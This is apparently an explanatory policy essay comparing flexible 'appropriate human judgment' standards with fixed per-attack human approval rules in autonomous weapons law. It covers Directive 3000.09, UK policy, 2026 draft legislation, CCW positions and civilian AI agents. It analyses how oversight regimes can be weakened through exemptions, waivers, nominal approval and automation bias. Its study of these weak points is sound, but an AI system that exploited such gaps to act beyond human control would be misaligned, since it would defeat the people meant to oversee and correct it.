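# Flexible judgment standards and fixed human approval rules in AI oversight law

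## Two ways to write a duty of human oversight

Human oversight means keeping people in charge of what automated systems do. It is a legal duty in a growing number of fields, and legislators and ministries have mostly written it in one of two forms. For a weapon that can find and attack targets by itself, one form requires the armed forces to build it so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The other requires a person to approve each attack before the weapon carries it out.

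An officer bound by a flexible judgment standard knows the aim but not how much human involvement will satisfy it. Under a fixed approval rule, she knows that someone must approve every time, even when there is no time to ask. Lawmakers now face the same choice for civilian AI, both for software that screens benefit claims or grants loans and for newer systems that buy things and send messages for users.

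### Rules and standards

A legal rule settles what a duty requires before anyone acts. For example, a driver can read a speed limit of 50 km/h off a sign, and a camera can enforce it. A legal standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", names a quality that conduct must have and leaves someone to decide afterwards what that required in the circumstances. A driver doing 55 on an empty road at noon breaks the rule but probably meets the standard, while one doing 45 past a school in fog obeys the rule but probably breaches the standard. Most traffic codes impose both, and legal scholars and economists have argued for decades about when each is the cheaper way to get people to drive well.

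In oversight law, a *judgment standard* is a legal duty to keep an "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" degree of human involvement, which is deliberately left for people to decide case by case. In a 2018 white paper cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US government described "appropriate" as "a flexible term" because no single level fits every case. An *approval rule* is a legal duty that a person approve each decision of a defined kind before it takes effect, whatever the context. Lawyers also call this a bright-line rule.

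One law can contain both kinds of provision. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that keeps the flexible phrase for weapons in general. The same draft prohibits any use of AI in the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

### The vocabulary of loops, weapons and agents

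An approval rule covers "each decision of a defined kind", so someone has to define the kind. For weapons, the usual unit is the *engagement*, a single use of force by a weapon against a target or a defined group of targets. Because an engagement can cover a group, one human choice can lead to many explosions. The Department of Defense, for example, lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model.

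It can also become outdated. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The Pentagon's definition does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt them individually. Like standards, rules have unclear cases, and this one arises from the unit the drafter chose to count.

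An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably fits the definition.

With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because she is distracted or has lost her radio link, the first system does not act, while the second goes ahead.

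These phrases fit official categories only loosely. Just Security matches "in the loop" to what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, one that engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. But under the Pentagon's definition, such a weapon can still track the target, control when it fires and steer itself to the target. The operator chooses whom to attack, perhaps well before the shot, which is less control than many people picture when they hear that a human is in the loop.

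Which phrase applies also depends on how people use the machine. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator *on* the loop. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on whether to attack. A law on oversight therefore has to govern how people configure and use a system as well as what engineers build into it.

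The civilian counterpart is the *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. An agent can send a refund letter and pay the refund, whereas a chatbot only drafts the letter. Agents again raise the question of what counts as one decision. An agent that fixes a fault in a company's software may take hundreds of small steps, so a drafter who wants human approval of "each decision" has to specify whether that means each command, each change that customers will notice, or the whole job.

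*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change with every round of releases, so the term suits a standard better than a rule. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, promises officials access to "frontier models" but doesn't define the term, though it defines eleven others. An order to adopt good tools can work without that definition, but a law that imposed a duty on frontier models alone would need some test to identify them. Frontier AI is also distinct from AI agents, since an agent may run on a frontier model or on a much weaker one.

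### How much, when, and who decides

People arguing about human oversight tend to treat three questions as one: how much human involvement the law requires, when people must provide it, and who decides whether it was enough.

A person may have no role after the system is activated, or she may have the power to stop it, have to approve its actions beforehand, or choose the target herself. The amount of human involvement also depends on how long she looks and what she can see, which are harder to put in a statute. An approval rule sets the point at which she decides but usually doesn't regulate how she examines the decision. This allows *nominal approval*, which meets the letter of a rule but involves no real examination.

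Separately, oversight duties can differ in when people exercise control. They can do so when they design a system, when they authorise a mission and set its limits, or when the system is about to carry out a single act. For an AI agent, the equivalents are the company's choice of which tools to give it, the user's choice of task and budget, and the approval of a single payment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) accepts either live supervision or limits set on the system's operation beforehand, so people can meet the British standard before the weapon fires. The American duty, as worded, applies to design, since it requires engineers to build weapons that *allow* commanders to exercise judgment.

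An approval rule can also apply at an early stage. Alongside its judgment standard, the Pentagon has a *senior review*, in which three high officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and three must approve them again before fielding. This is a fixed approval rule for deciding whether to have the weapon. The label "the flexible model" therefore fits how the American policy treats individual attacks, but not how it treats procurement.

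The question of who decides whether oversight is sufficient gets the least attention. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon that needs senior review, its own officials verify that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, so the department that wants the weapon also judges the oversight. The White House memorandum that ordered an update of the Pentagon's policy states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. Approval rules also need a judge when there is a dispute over whether a two-second click counts as approval, although they seem to need one less, since either someone approved or nobody did. Even a willing judge can do little without records of how a system performed. The Senate committee's draft would require the military to keep records of how a system selected its targets and to maintain a repository of failures and near misses.

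People who disagree about oversight are often answering different questions. A campaigner insists that a person approve every strike. An officer replies that people tested the weapon, approved it and chose where to send it. Both can sincerely claim to favour human control, but they disagree mainly about the stage at which people should exercise it. Official wording can obscure all three questions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports the US Treasury Secretary's account of an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents. A commitment to "involve humans" could mean that a person must approve every strike, or only that someone signed off on the weapon's design years earlier.

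### When a standard asks for more than a rule

Many people consider the approval rule strict and the judgment standard lenient, and this is true for a ship under missile attack. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of hypersonic weapons, against which a ship's defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. The British standard allows this, but an approval rule without exceptions would forbid it and put the crew in danger.

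A weapon system is operating in a town where fighters and residents share the streets. It marks a building, and four seconds later the operator presses a key to approve the strike. That is enough to satisfy an approval rule. Under a judgment standard, it can also matter whether she knew how the system tends to fail, whether the display showed her what it was doing, and whether anyone had considered who else was inside. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, the American directive also requires it to break off or seek further input from the operator. A bare approval rule has no such requirement, because the operator has already given her approval.

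A standard can even exclude a system that an approval rule would allow. The British ministry concedes that some weapon concepts "may prove impossible to deliver in a safe and responsible manner", and adding a human approval step would not necessarily make them safe or responsible.

The same reversal appears in an office. Suppose an agent handles a company's payments and the law requires a person to approve each one. The manager confirms a €4 parking charge and a €400,000 transfer to an unfamiliar supplier with the same click. Under a standard, she might be allowed to leave the parking charge to the agent but have to call the supplier and get a colleague's signature before approving the transfer. However, a standard requires those extra checks only if someone with authority interprets it that way, and the company, which wants the payments to go through quickly, will usually interpret it first.

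### Why civilian lawmakers should read military policy

Defence ministries faced this problem early. The Department of Defense (2012) put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a directive that a former Pentagon official, writing in War on the Rocks, calls the world's first policy on autonomous weapon systems. The department kept the phrase when it reissued the directive in 2023, a year after Britain published its own version. Officials have therefore had to work with a written judgment standard, and with misreadings of it, for fourteen years. The same official says that many inside the Pentagon believed the 2012 text prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups outside suspected the department of stockpiling them.

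In June 2026 the White House ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The Senate committee's draft would move the standard from departmental policy into statute and spell out some of what it requires, including a means for people to intervene or shut a system down. Both steps are attempts to address known weaknesses of a standard, which are that it becomes outdated and that no one can say exactly what it means.

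Only part of this carries over to civilian agents. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover an agent that writes code or moves money, even inside the Pentagon. According to Just Security, it is unclear where "agentic warfare" would fall, a term the company Scale AI uses for AI that plans and carries out multi-step military actions. Soldiers also work under a chain of command, and the armed services must certify that operators have trained on the system they use, whereas the person supervising a civilian agent may have only just installed it. Still, military and civilian AI already overlap. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

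### What different kinds of evidence can show

Legal texts show what drafters required and what they left open, but not what people did afterwards. Legal theory predicts which form of duty should work under which conditions, such as when the same decision recurs thousands of times or when cases differ widely. Those predictions need to be tested against real decisions.

Combat records come closest to the hardest conditions, when lives are at stake and people have seconds to decide. But militaries release these records selectively, and investigators write up accidents far more often than uneventful days, so it is hard to tell from them how often human approval prevents a mistake. In experiments, researchers can measure this by planting errors in a machine's advice, varying how much time people have, and counting the errors they miss. Experiments are also the best way to measure *automation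 bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite other evidence. Their drawback is that participants seldom have much to lose.

Court rulings deal most directly with who decides, since a judge may have to rule on whether a particular official's involvement was enough. But they cover only the disputes that someone had the money and patience to bring. Companies that run AI agents have a different kind of record, logs of what people approved, refused and interrupted in ordinary work, on a scale no laboratory can match. These logs can show that a user approved a command after two seconds, but not whether she had read it.

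## The American and British standards: their wording and how they have been applied

The American standard is one sentence in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. It requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rest of the directive deals mainly with testing, training and high-level approvals. Britain's standard, in a 2022 policy statement, is about as short.

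### What the American wording requires

The duty applies to a weapon's design, so a programme office breaches it by building a weapon that leaves no room for human judgment. A commander who fails to exercise judgment when the weapon allows it does not breach this duty, though she may breach the next paragraph of the directive. That paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and to obey the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are standing orders on when troops may use force.

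The judgment must cover "the use of force", which is wider than a single engagement. A person can meet the standard by studying the area, deciding that the weapon suits it and launching the weapon. The weapon can then operate by itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains. So the directive does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published shortly before the 2023 reissue, says that phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the new text does not contain it either.

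Officials still talk as if Directive 3000.09 required human approval. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed defence official who said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous functions. That may fairly describe how American forces have behaved, but it misdescribes the directive's text, and a voter who hears it will reasonably conclude that the United States has an approval rule.

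The directive also does not firmly require that a person be able to stop a weapon. Weapon displays must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. But the definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems with or without an operator override. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis on the West Point military academy's law-of-war site, describes the standard as meaning in practice that commanders can intervene in and override a system when necessary, but only "operator-supervised" weapons allow this by definition.

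Most of the standard's practical content comes from the clauses on testing and training. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, for instance by using jamming or decoys. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order further trials of any new operating state. The display must show operators which actions they must take and which the system will take. An inspector can check these requirements without first settling what "appropriate" means. For example, she can fail a display that leaves a trained operator unsure whether the weapon is armed.

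The drafters also left room for judgment here. Under the directive, engineers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Minimising does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. An army could hardly operate under such a rule, but someone still has to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

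The testers also need staff and money. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds. If Congress approves the cut, the standard will become weaker in practice even if its wording stays the same.

The directive covers less than its title, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, suggests. It excludes unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire, and mines, which detonate without anyone deciding at the time. It also excludes cyber capabilities, such as an autonomous program that shuts down a power station's computers. It does cover weapons that apply non-lethal or non-kinetic force, such as a weapon that jams a radar.

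### The senior review, its exemptions and its waiver

The senior review is the directive's fixed approval rule for acquiring autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

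At the first stage, reviewers look mostly at designs and plans. They verify that the design would let people exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon would stay within the time and area its commander intends, and that its method of choosing targets accounts for risks to everything that is not a target. They also need a preliminary legal review. By the second stage, the services must have demonstrated that the displays, doctrine and training work, and engineers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

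Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or, in the largest programmes, at a milestone in the Pentagon's purchasing process. Fielding means operational use and does not include tests, exercises or experiments. A team can therefore do a good deal of early work on an autonomous weapon before any of the senior officials has to approve it.

Many weapons that most people would call autonomous never need the review. The table applies the directive's exemptions to some invented examples.

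| Proposed weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator picked | No | It engages only targets that a person selected |
| Gun on a crewed ship that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches | No | Supervised defence of a crewed platform against objects |
| The same gun protecting an uncrewed boat on operations | No | Supervised defence of a deployed uncrewed vessel |
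| Jammer that picks enemy radars by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| The ship's gun with nobody able to intervene | Yes | The defensive exemptions require supervision |
| Supervised sentry gun that picks out people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes | It selects its own targets and fits no exemption |

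The Department of Defense's 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons only when they protected manned installations or platforms, and barred them from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 edition still bars them from selecting humans, but extends the exemption to the protection of drones and uncrewed vessels, and to networked defences located some distance from the base they protect. The Department presumably made the original exemption because a crew under missile attack cannot wait for permission. That reason is weaker when a drone or uncrewed vessel is under attack, although losing an expensive one still matters to a commander.

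The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, in the first row of the table, is also difficult to apply because it depends on what a system "is intended" to do. It includes missiles that find their target only after launch. Crews firing these missiles rely on tactics to make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in view when the sensor switches on. Just Security points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy confine them to that role. A weapon with both modes needs the review if its makers intend it to use both. Intentions can change quickly in a war, so the directive forbids commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon outside its exemption without new approval.

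The armed service or agency developing a new weapon makes the first judgment about which category it belongs in, and so whether the approval rule applies. The developer must submit the weapon if it needs review, and the purchasing rules must require the developer to document any claim of exemption. A working group of officials from across the department advises on borderline cases, but only when the developer's representatives ask.

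Software updates raise a similar question, because a weapon that has passed the review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. This test is workable for a missile whose design stays the same for twenty years, but when a drone's maker retrains its recognition software every few weeks, officials must keep deciding how much change is substantial. The approval rule therefore includes a small judgment standard.

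In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes", and the criticism has some force, since a military at war can describe almost any need as urgent. According to an older Congressional Research Service primer, the 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, although a separate clause still requires the services to carry out legal reviews of every weapon they buy or modify.

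The waiver covers only the review. The duty to design for appropriate human judgment still applies, as does the duty of care on those who use the weapon. In an emergency, the Pentagon can therefore suspend its fixed rule while its flexible standard stays in force. The drafters could make the standard permanent because it can be adapted to circumstances, whereas a rule that requires six approvals has to be suspended entirely when there is no time to collect them.

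Congress has since passed a law for the 2026 fiscal year that requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, the system involved and the expected duration, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, and it may include a classified annex.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed about its use

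The Pentagon apparently sent no weapons through the senior review between 2012 and March 2019. A spokesperson said that month that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The exemptions probably explain much of this. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, cited Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, to show that the military had long experience with autonomous weapons. The exemptions cover supervised defences of that kind. Many people in the Pentagon wrongly thought the policy banned autonomous weapons, which may have kept other proposals from reaching the reviewers. The statement is also compatible with waivers, since a weapon with a waiver has not "been required" to undergo review.

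A count of zero does not show how strict the reviewers would have been. The process may have deterred bad ideas, and CSIS did call it "incredibly rigorous", but it could equally have had no effect on anything the Pentagon wanted to build. Nobody has published which programmes changed course to avoid the review, which is the information needed to tell these explanations apart.

The 2023 revision was partly meant to fix the confusion. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of it, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) that his team wanted a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon. The team added the working group and a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the longer text would help developers and imposed no major new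 limits on autonomous weapons.

After that the Pentagon stopped giving figures. Through the summer and autumn of 2023, DefenseScoop repeatedly asked whether any weapon had entered or passed the review, and spokespeople said they could not comment on any particular system. In August, a senior official working on autonomy said that "we have started that process" but that the details were classified. That February, soon after the reissue, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic had written that the review appeared never to have been used, though it acknowledged that there was little transparency. If both were right, the first reviews began between February and August.

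In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security reads the directive as implying that the military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the department has never said so directly. Members of the congressional defence committees should know more, because a law passed for the 2025 fiscal year requires that they receive an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

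This secrecy is a particular problem for a judgment standard, because people outside an institution usually learn what a word like "appropriate" means from the institution's past decisions. If the Pentagon had published even short summaries of two approvals and one refusal, an engineer at a drone company could compare her design with them. She now has only the 2023 text, the flow chart and whatever the working group tells her in private.

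### The revisions of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum that ordered a new edition of the directive within 90 days. The memorandum gives little guidance on what the new edition should contain. The new edition should take account of fast-moving AI capabilities and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. It also has to fit the memorandum's general policy of speeding up the military's use of AI and removing unnecessary barriers to it.

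The memorandum does not mention human judgment. Its only reference to human oversight is a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it. Its nearest equivalent to a control requirement is that AI systems be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is closer to a human on the loop than in the loop. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads responsible, though in a passage about civil liberties and privacy rather than targeting. It does not require the Pentagon to either keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

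Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defence secretary a week later. He asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or reduces people's ability to exercise judgment over force. His argument is mostly about American interests, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) sets it out at more length. He argues that hastily fielded weapons may hit American or allied troops, and that the United States could lose its bases in a host country if an accident kills civilians there. An adversary who understands this has a reason to trick a weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

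Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had written the 2023 edition to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Soldiers do have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might hit their own side, but those reasons offer less protection to civilians in the target area. This is why Gallego also asked in his letter whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm.

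The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December there was no public sign of a new edition, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Congress may know more, because the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.

A second change concerns how targets are chosen, before anyone fires. Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on this, according to the Russian tabloid Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). The headline is that the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets in future wars, but the article's summary of the documents mentions only a more important role for AI in the process. This is a second-hand account from a hostile country's press, so it is weak evidence, and the milder version is safer to believe.

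Even the milder version exposes a gap in the directive, which regulates weapon systems. Software that sifts intelligence and recommends a list of buildings to bomb is arguably not a weapon system, so a commander could act on its list using ordinary bombs without the directive applying. The CSIS paper on defining autonomy proposes to close the gap by treating this software as a weapon system. The proposal makes sense if the software in effect decides what to strike. But it would also cover many programs that only organise information, and the Pentagon would need some way to distinguish the two.

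The Senate Armed Services Committee addressed part of this problem in its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June. Much of the bill's language follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed that the committee's Republican majority accepted as a basis. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

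A small change of wording in the draft could matter. The directive requires a design that *allows* people to exercise appropriate judgment, while the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. If an officer approves forty strikes without looking at them, her weapon may still comply with the directive, but her conduct would put the department in breach of the draft, though someone would have to be in a position to notice. According to NOTUS, the draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, which would cover at least some of the targeting software that the directive misses.

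Besides a means of intervention or shutdown, the draft requires a system to allow human operators to supervise it, include fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, and give controllers adequate data to monitor it. The required targeting records would cover the data and logic behind each selection, so an investigator could reconstruct what the operator saw and compare it with what she approved.

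The scope of the supervision clause is less clear. A drone that hunts radars in a heavily jammed area may be out of contact for most of its flight. It would comply if "allow for supervision" means only that it must have a radio link and an abort command, but not if someone must be able to reach it throughout the attack. Under the second reading, the bill would prohibit many of the weapons that armies want precisely because jamming cannot stop them. The first reading seems likelier, given the committee's enthusiasm for autonomy.

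The draft does not detail what appropriate human judgment would look like, as NOTUS observes. It leaves "appropriate" undefined even though the committee incorporated much of a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), whose stated purpose is to set requirements for human judgment in the use of force. The draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June, and Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December.

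### The British version

The British standard is, on its face, stricter than the American one. The UK Ministry of Defence says that "there must be context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, whereas the American directive requires only that weapons allow for human involvement.

The next sentence relaxes this considerably, since limits set beforehand count as well as live supervision. Suppose an officer sends out a drone with orders to attack only radar transmitters, inside a box ten kilometres wide, for the next half hour. She has exercised control through parameters, and she can then turn to something else. But an officer who sets the box to cover a whole province and the time to a month has also set parameters. The sentence does not distinguish between the two cases. The ministry relies on officials to do that when they consider each system.

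The ministry works this way because it generally distrusts early limits. It compares AI to electricity, and observes that people planning a ship first decide what the ship is for and then deal with the hazards through design, testing and operating procedures, rather than starting with a debate about whether electricity can be safe. It argues that limits it imposed on itself at the start "would risk being arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated". This argument applies to fixed rules of any kind, and it is fair about technical details. But a rule about who must approve an attack goes out of date more slowly than a rule about software, because it concerns the person and would still make sense if the machine behind the recommendation changed completely.

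The British policy is still sceptical about autonomy. The ministry says that a more autonomous system is not necessarily more capable, and that it pairs people with machines by default. It also thinks armed forces can get most of the benefit of AI, which lies in speed and accuracy, without giving a machine "problematic levels of discretion". If that is right, speed and human judgment should conflict less often than the example of hypersonic missiles suggests.

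The ministry also decides whether human involvement was sufficient. Officials are to determine how much is necessary as systematically as they conduct the legal reviews of new weapons that the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Each major branch of the ministry has an accountable officer for AI ethics, and a panel of outside experts gives advice. The Defence Safety Authority, which can set and enforce safety regulations within defence, is somewhat more independent, and its accident branch can investigate when something goes wrong. These investigations are "no-blame", which helps investigators get honest answers from frightened operators but also means they will not rule on whether an operator breached a duty.

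The British approach covers more than the American one. The ministry's ethical principles for AI apply to everything from back-office software to weapons, including decision aids, so they cover a program that recommends targets whether or not it counts as a weapon. But the principles are general, and the firm statement about human involvement applies only to weapons that find and attack targets.

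A House of Lords committee examined the policy in 2023, objected that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and recommended adopting one. The government declined in February 2024. Later that year the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive to its own staff on dependable AI, which turns the principles of 2022 into procedures for project teams. The government's refusal is consistent with its dislike of early limits, but a definition is useful even to people who prefer standards. The American directive has one, so it can require named officials to approve a particular class of weapon. Without a definition, people outside the ministry will find it harder to tell which projects should have received the most scrutiny.

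### The dispute over "appropriate"

Critics have complained since 2012 that the American standard is unclear. The Harvard clinic objects that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level of human judgment is. The Arms Control Association and Just Security, which are less opposed to such weapons, agree that the phrase has no clear or settled definition. Critics argue that nobody can show that a weapon fails the standard without being able to say what the standard requires.

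American officials reply that they left the phrase open on purpose. The US mission to the United Nations said so in a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, and the government's 2018 white paper developed the point. The right level of judgment can differ between weapons, between land and sea, between kinds of war, and even between functions of one weapon. Steering towards a target, for example, needs less human attention than choosing it. Analysts at the Lieber Institute say that an anti-drone system at a base under heavy attack may need less live human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit) over a crowded city.

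Variation between cases is a good reason not to set a single threshold, such as thirty seconds of examination for every target, but it does not explain why there should be no published guidance for any case. Just Security says the right level of human judgment depends on factors including what the weapon does, how much time there is, where it operates and how it might fail. The Pentagon could publish a list of these factors itself, with worked examples showing which combinations call for live approval. Tax authorities routinely do this for vague terms in tax law, and the terms stay flexible.

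The United States seems to want more than flexibility. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, over 70 states supported a binding standard of either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The second phrase is flexible and close to Britain's, but the United States still opposed it. According to the Lieber Institute, it argued that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that adversaries would not feel bound by new limits, and that people remain responsible in any case. Its delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

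Replacing control with good faith would mean that an investigator asks about the operator's state of mind, rather than partly about whether she could have stopped the machine. An exhausted officer who trusts a faulty recommendation and approves a strike on the wrong house may well have acted in good faith. She would have had little control over the result, and under the American wording it is hard to see who would have fallen short. The United States answers that commanders, operators and those who approved the weapon all remain accountable, but accountability spread over so many people is difficult to enforce against any one of them.

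The Lieber Institute's analysts broadly sympathize with the American position but warn that without stronger safeguards, the flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive". They propose minimum procedures for reviewing a target, systems that can better explain their recommendations, and stricter control of high-risk functions. The last proposal would keep "appropriate" as the general test but add fixed requirements for the most dangerous decisions. Several members of Congress and a large group of governments want to go further and require a person to approve every attack.

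## Demands for human approval of each attack

On a close reading, most governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons are asking for something looser than human approval of every attack, though they often sound as if they want exactly that. The、strict demand comes mainly from campaigners and a few legislators, except on nuclear launch, where governments that agree on little else support it.

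### Who asks for approval, and in what words

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", the best-known phrasing of this demand. Because the control must cover individual attacks, an army cannot meet the demand just by testing a weapon well and sending it to a sensible place. In 2018 the European Parliament similarly urged a ban on weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets".

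Neither phrase mentions approval, and a person might control an attack in other ways, such as choosing the target herself. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and campaigner, set out the options as five levels of control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
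4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

An approval rule requires at least level three. Sharkey, one of the best-known advocates of human control, thought that level inadequate because of automation bias.

Governments have been less exact in their demands. They have discussed autonomous weapons mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2021 Brazil, Mexico and Chile asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that made life-and-death decisions or lacked human control, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). A group of ten that included Argentina, the Philippines and Palestine wanted to prohibit fully autonomous and antipersonnel autonomous weapons, along with any that lacked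 sufficient "oversight, or explainability".

A ban on machines that make life-and-death decisions comes close to an approval rule, at least for attacks on people. But it leaves open who "makes" the decision when an officer orders a drone to destroy any artillery it finds in a valley and the drone finds some. The officer could say she decided, while a campaigner could say the drone did.

The same uncertainty affects larger counts of support. In 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres summarised the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports that he found "widespread recognition" that human control is essential. A government can hold that view and still think that control at the planning stage is enough.

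### The Red Cross proposal and "meaningful human control"

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes limits on what autonomous weapons may target, although people often mistakenly think it asks for approval of each strike. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles.

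The limit on objects is meant for targets whose status changes. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while an army uses it to carry troops in the morning. By the afternoon it may be carrying commuters again, and a weapon launched earlier might not detect the change. A tank, by contrast, remains a military object all day. The ICRC argues for the ban on targeting people partly on the grounds that a machine would struggle to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and criminals.

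The ICRC's position limits what a weapon may attack by itself, whereas an approval rule requires a person to agree before each attack. "Meaningful human control" is broader than either, since many of its supporters accept limits on area, time and type of target as a form of control. The table applies the three positions to invented cases.

| Case | Approval rule without exceptions | Red Cross proposal | "Meaningful human control" |
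| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone searches a small area of desert for tanks and attacks them by itself | Forbidden | Allowed, within limits | Many supporters would allow it |
| The same drone searches for soldiers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Supporters disagree |
| Ship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself | Forbidden | Allowed | Generally allowed |
| Operator approves a strike on a person after a four-second look | Allowed | Outside the proposed ban, since a person intervened | Probably not enough control |

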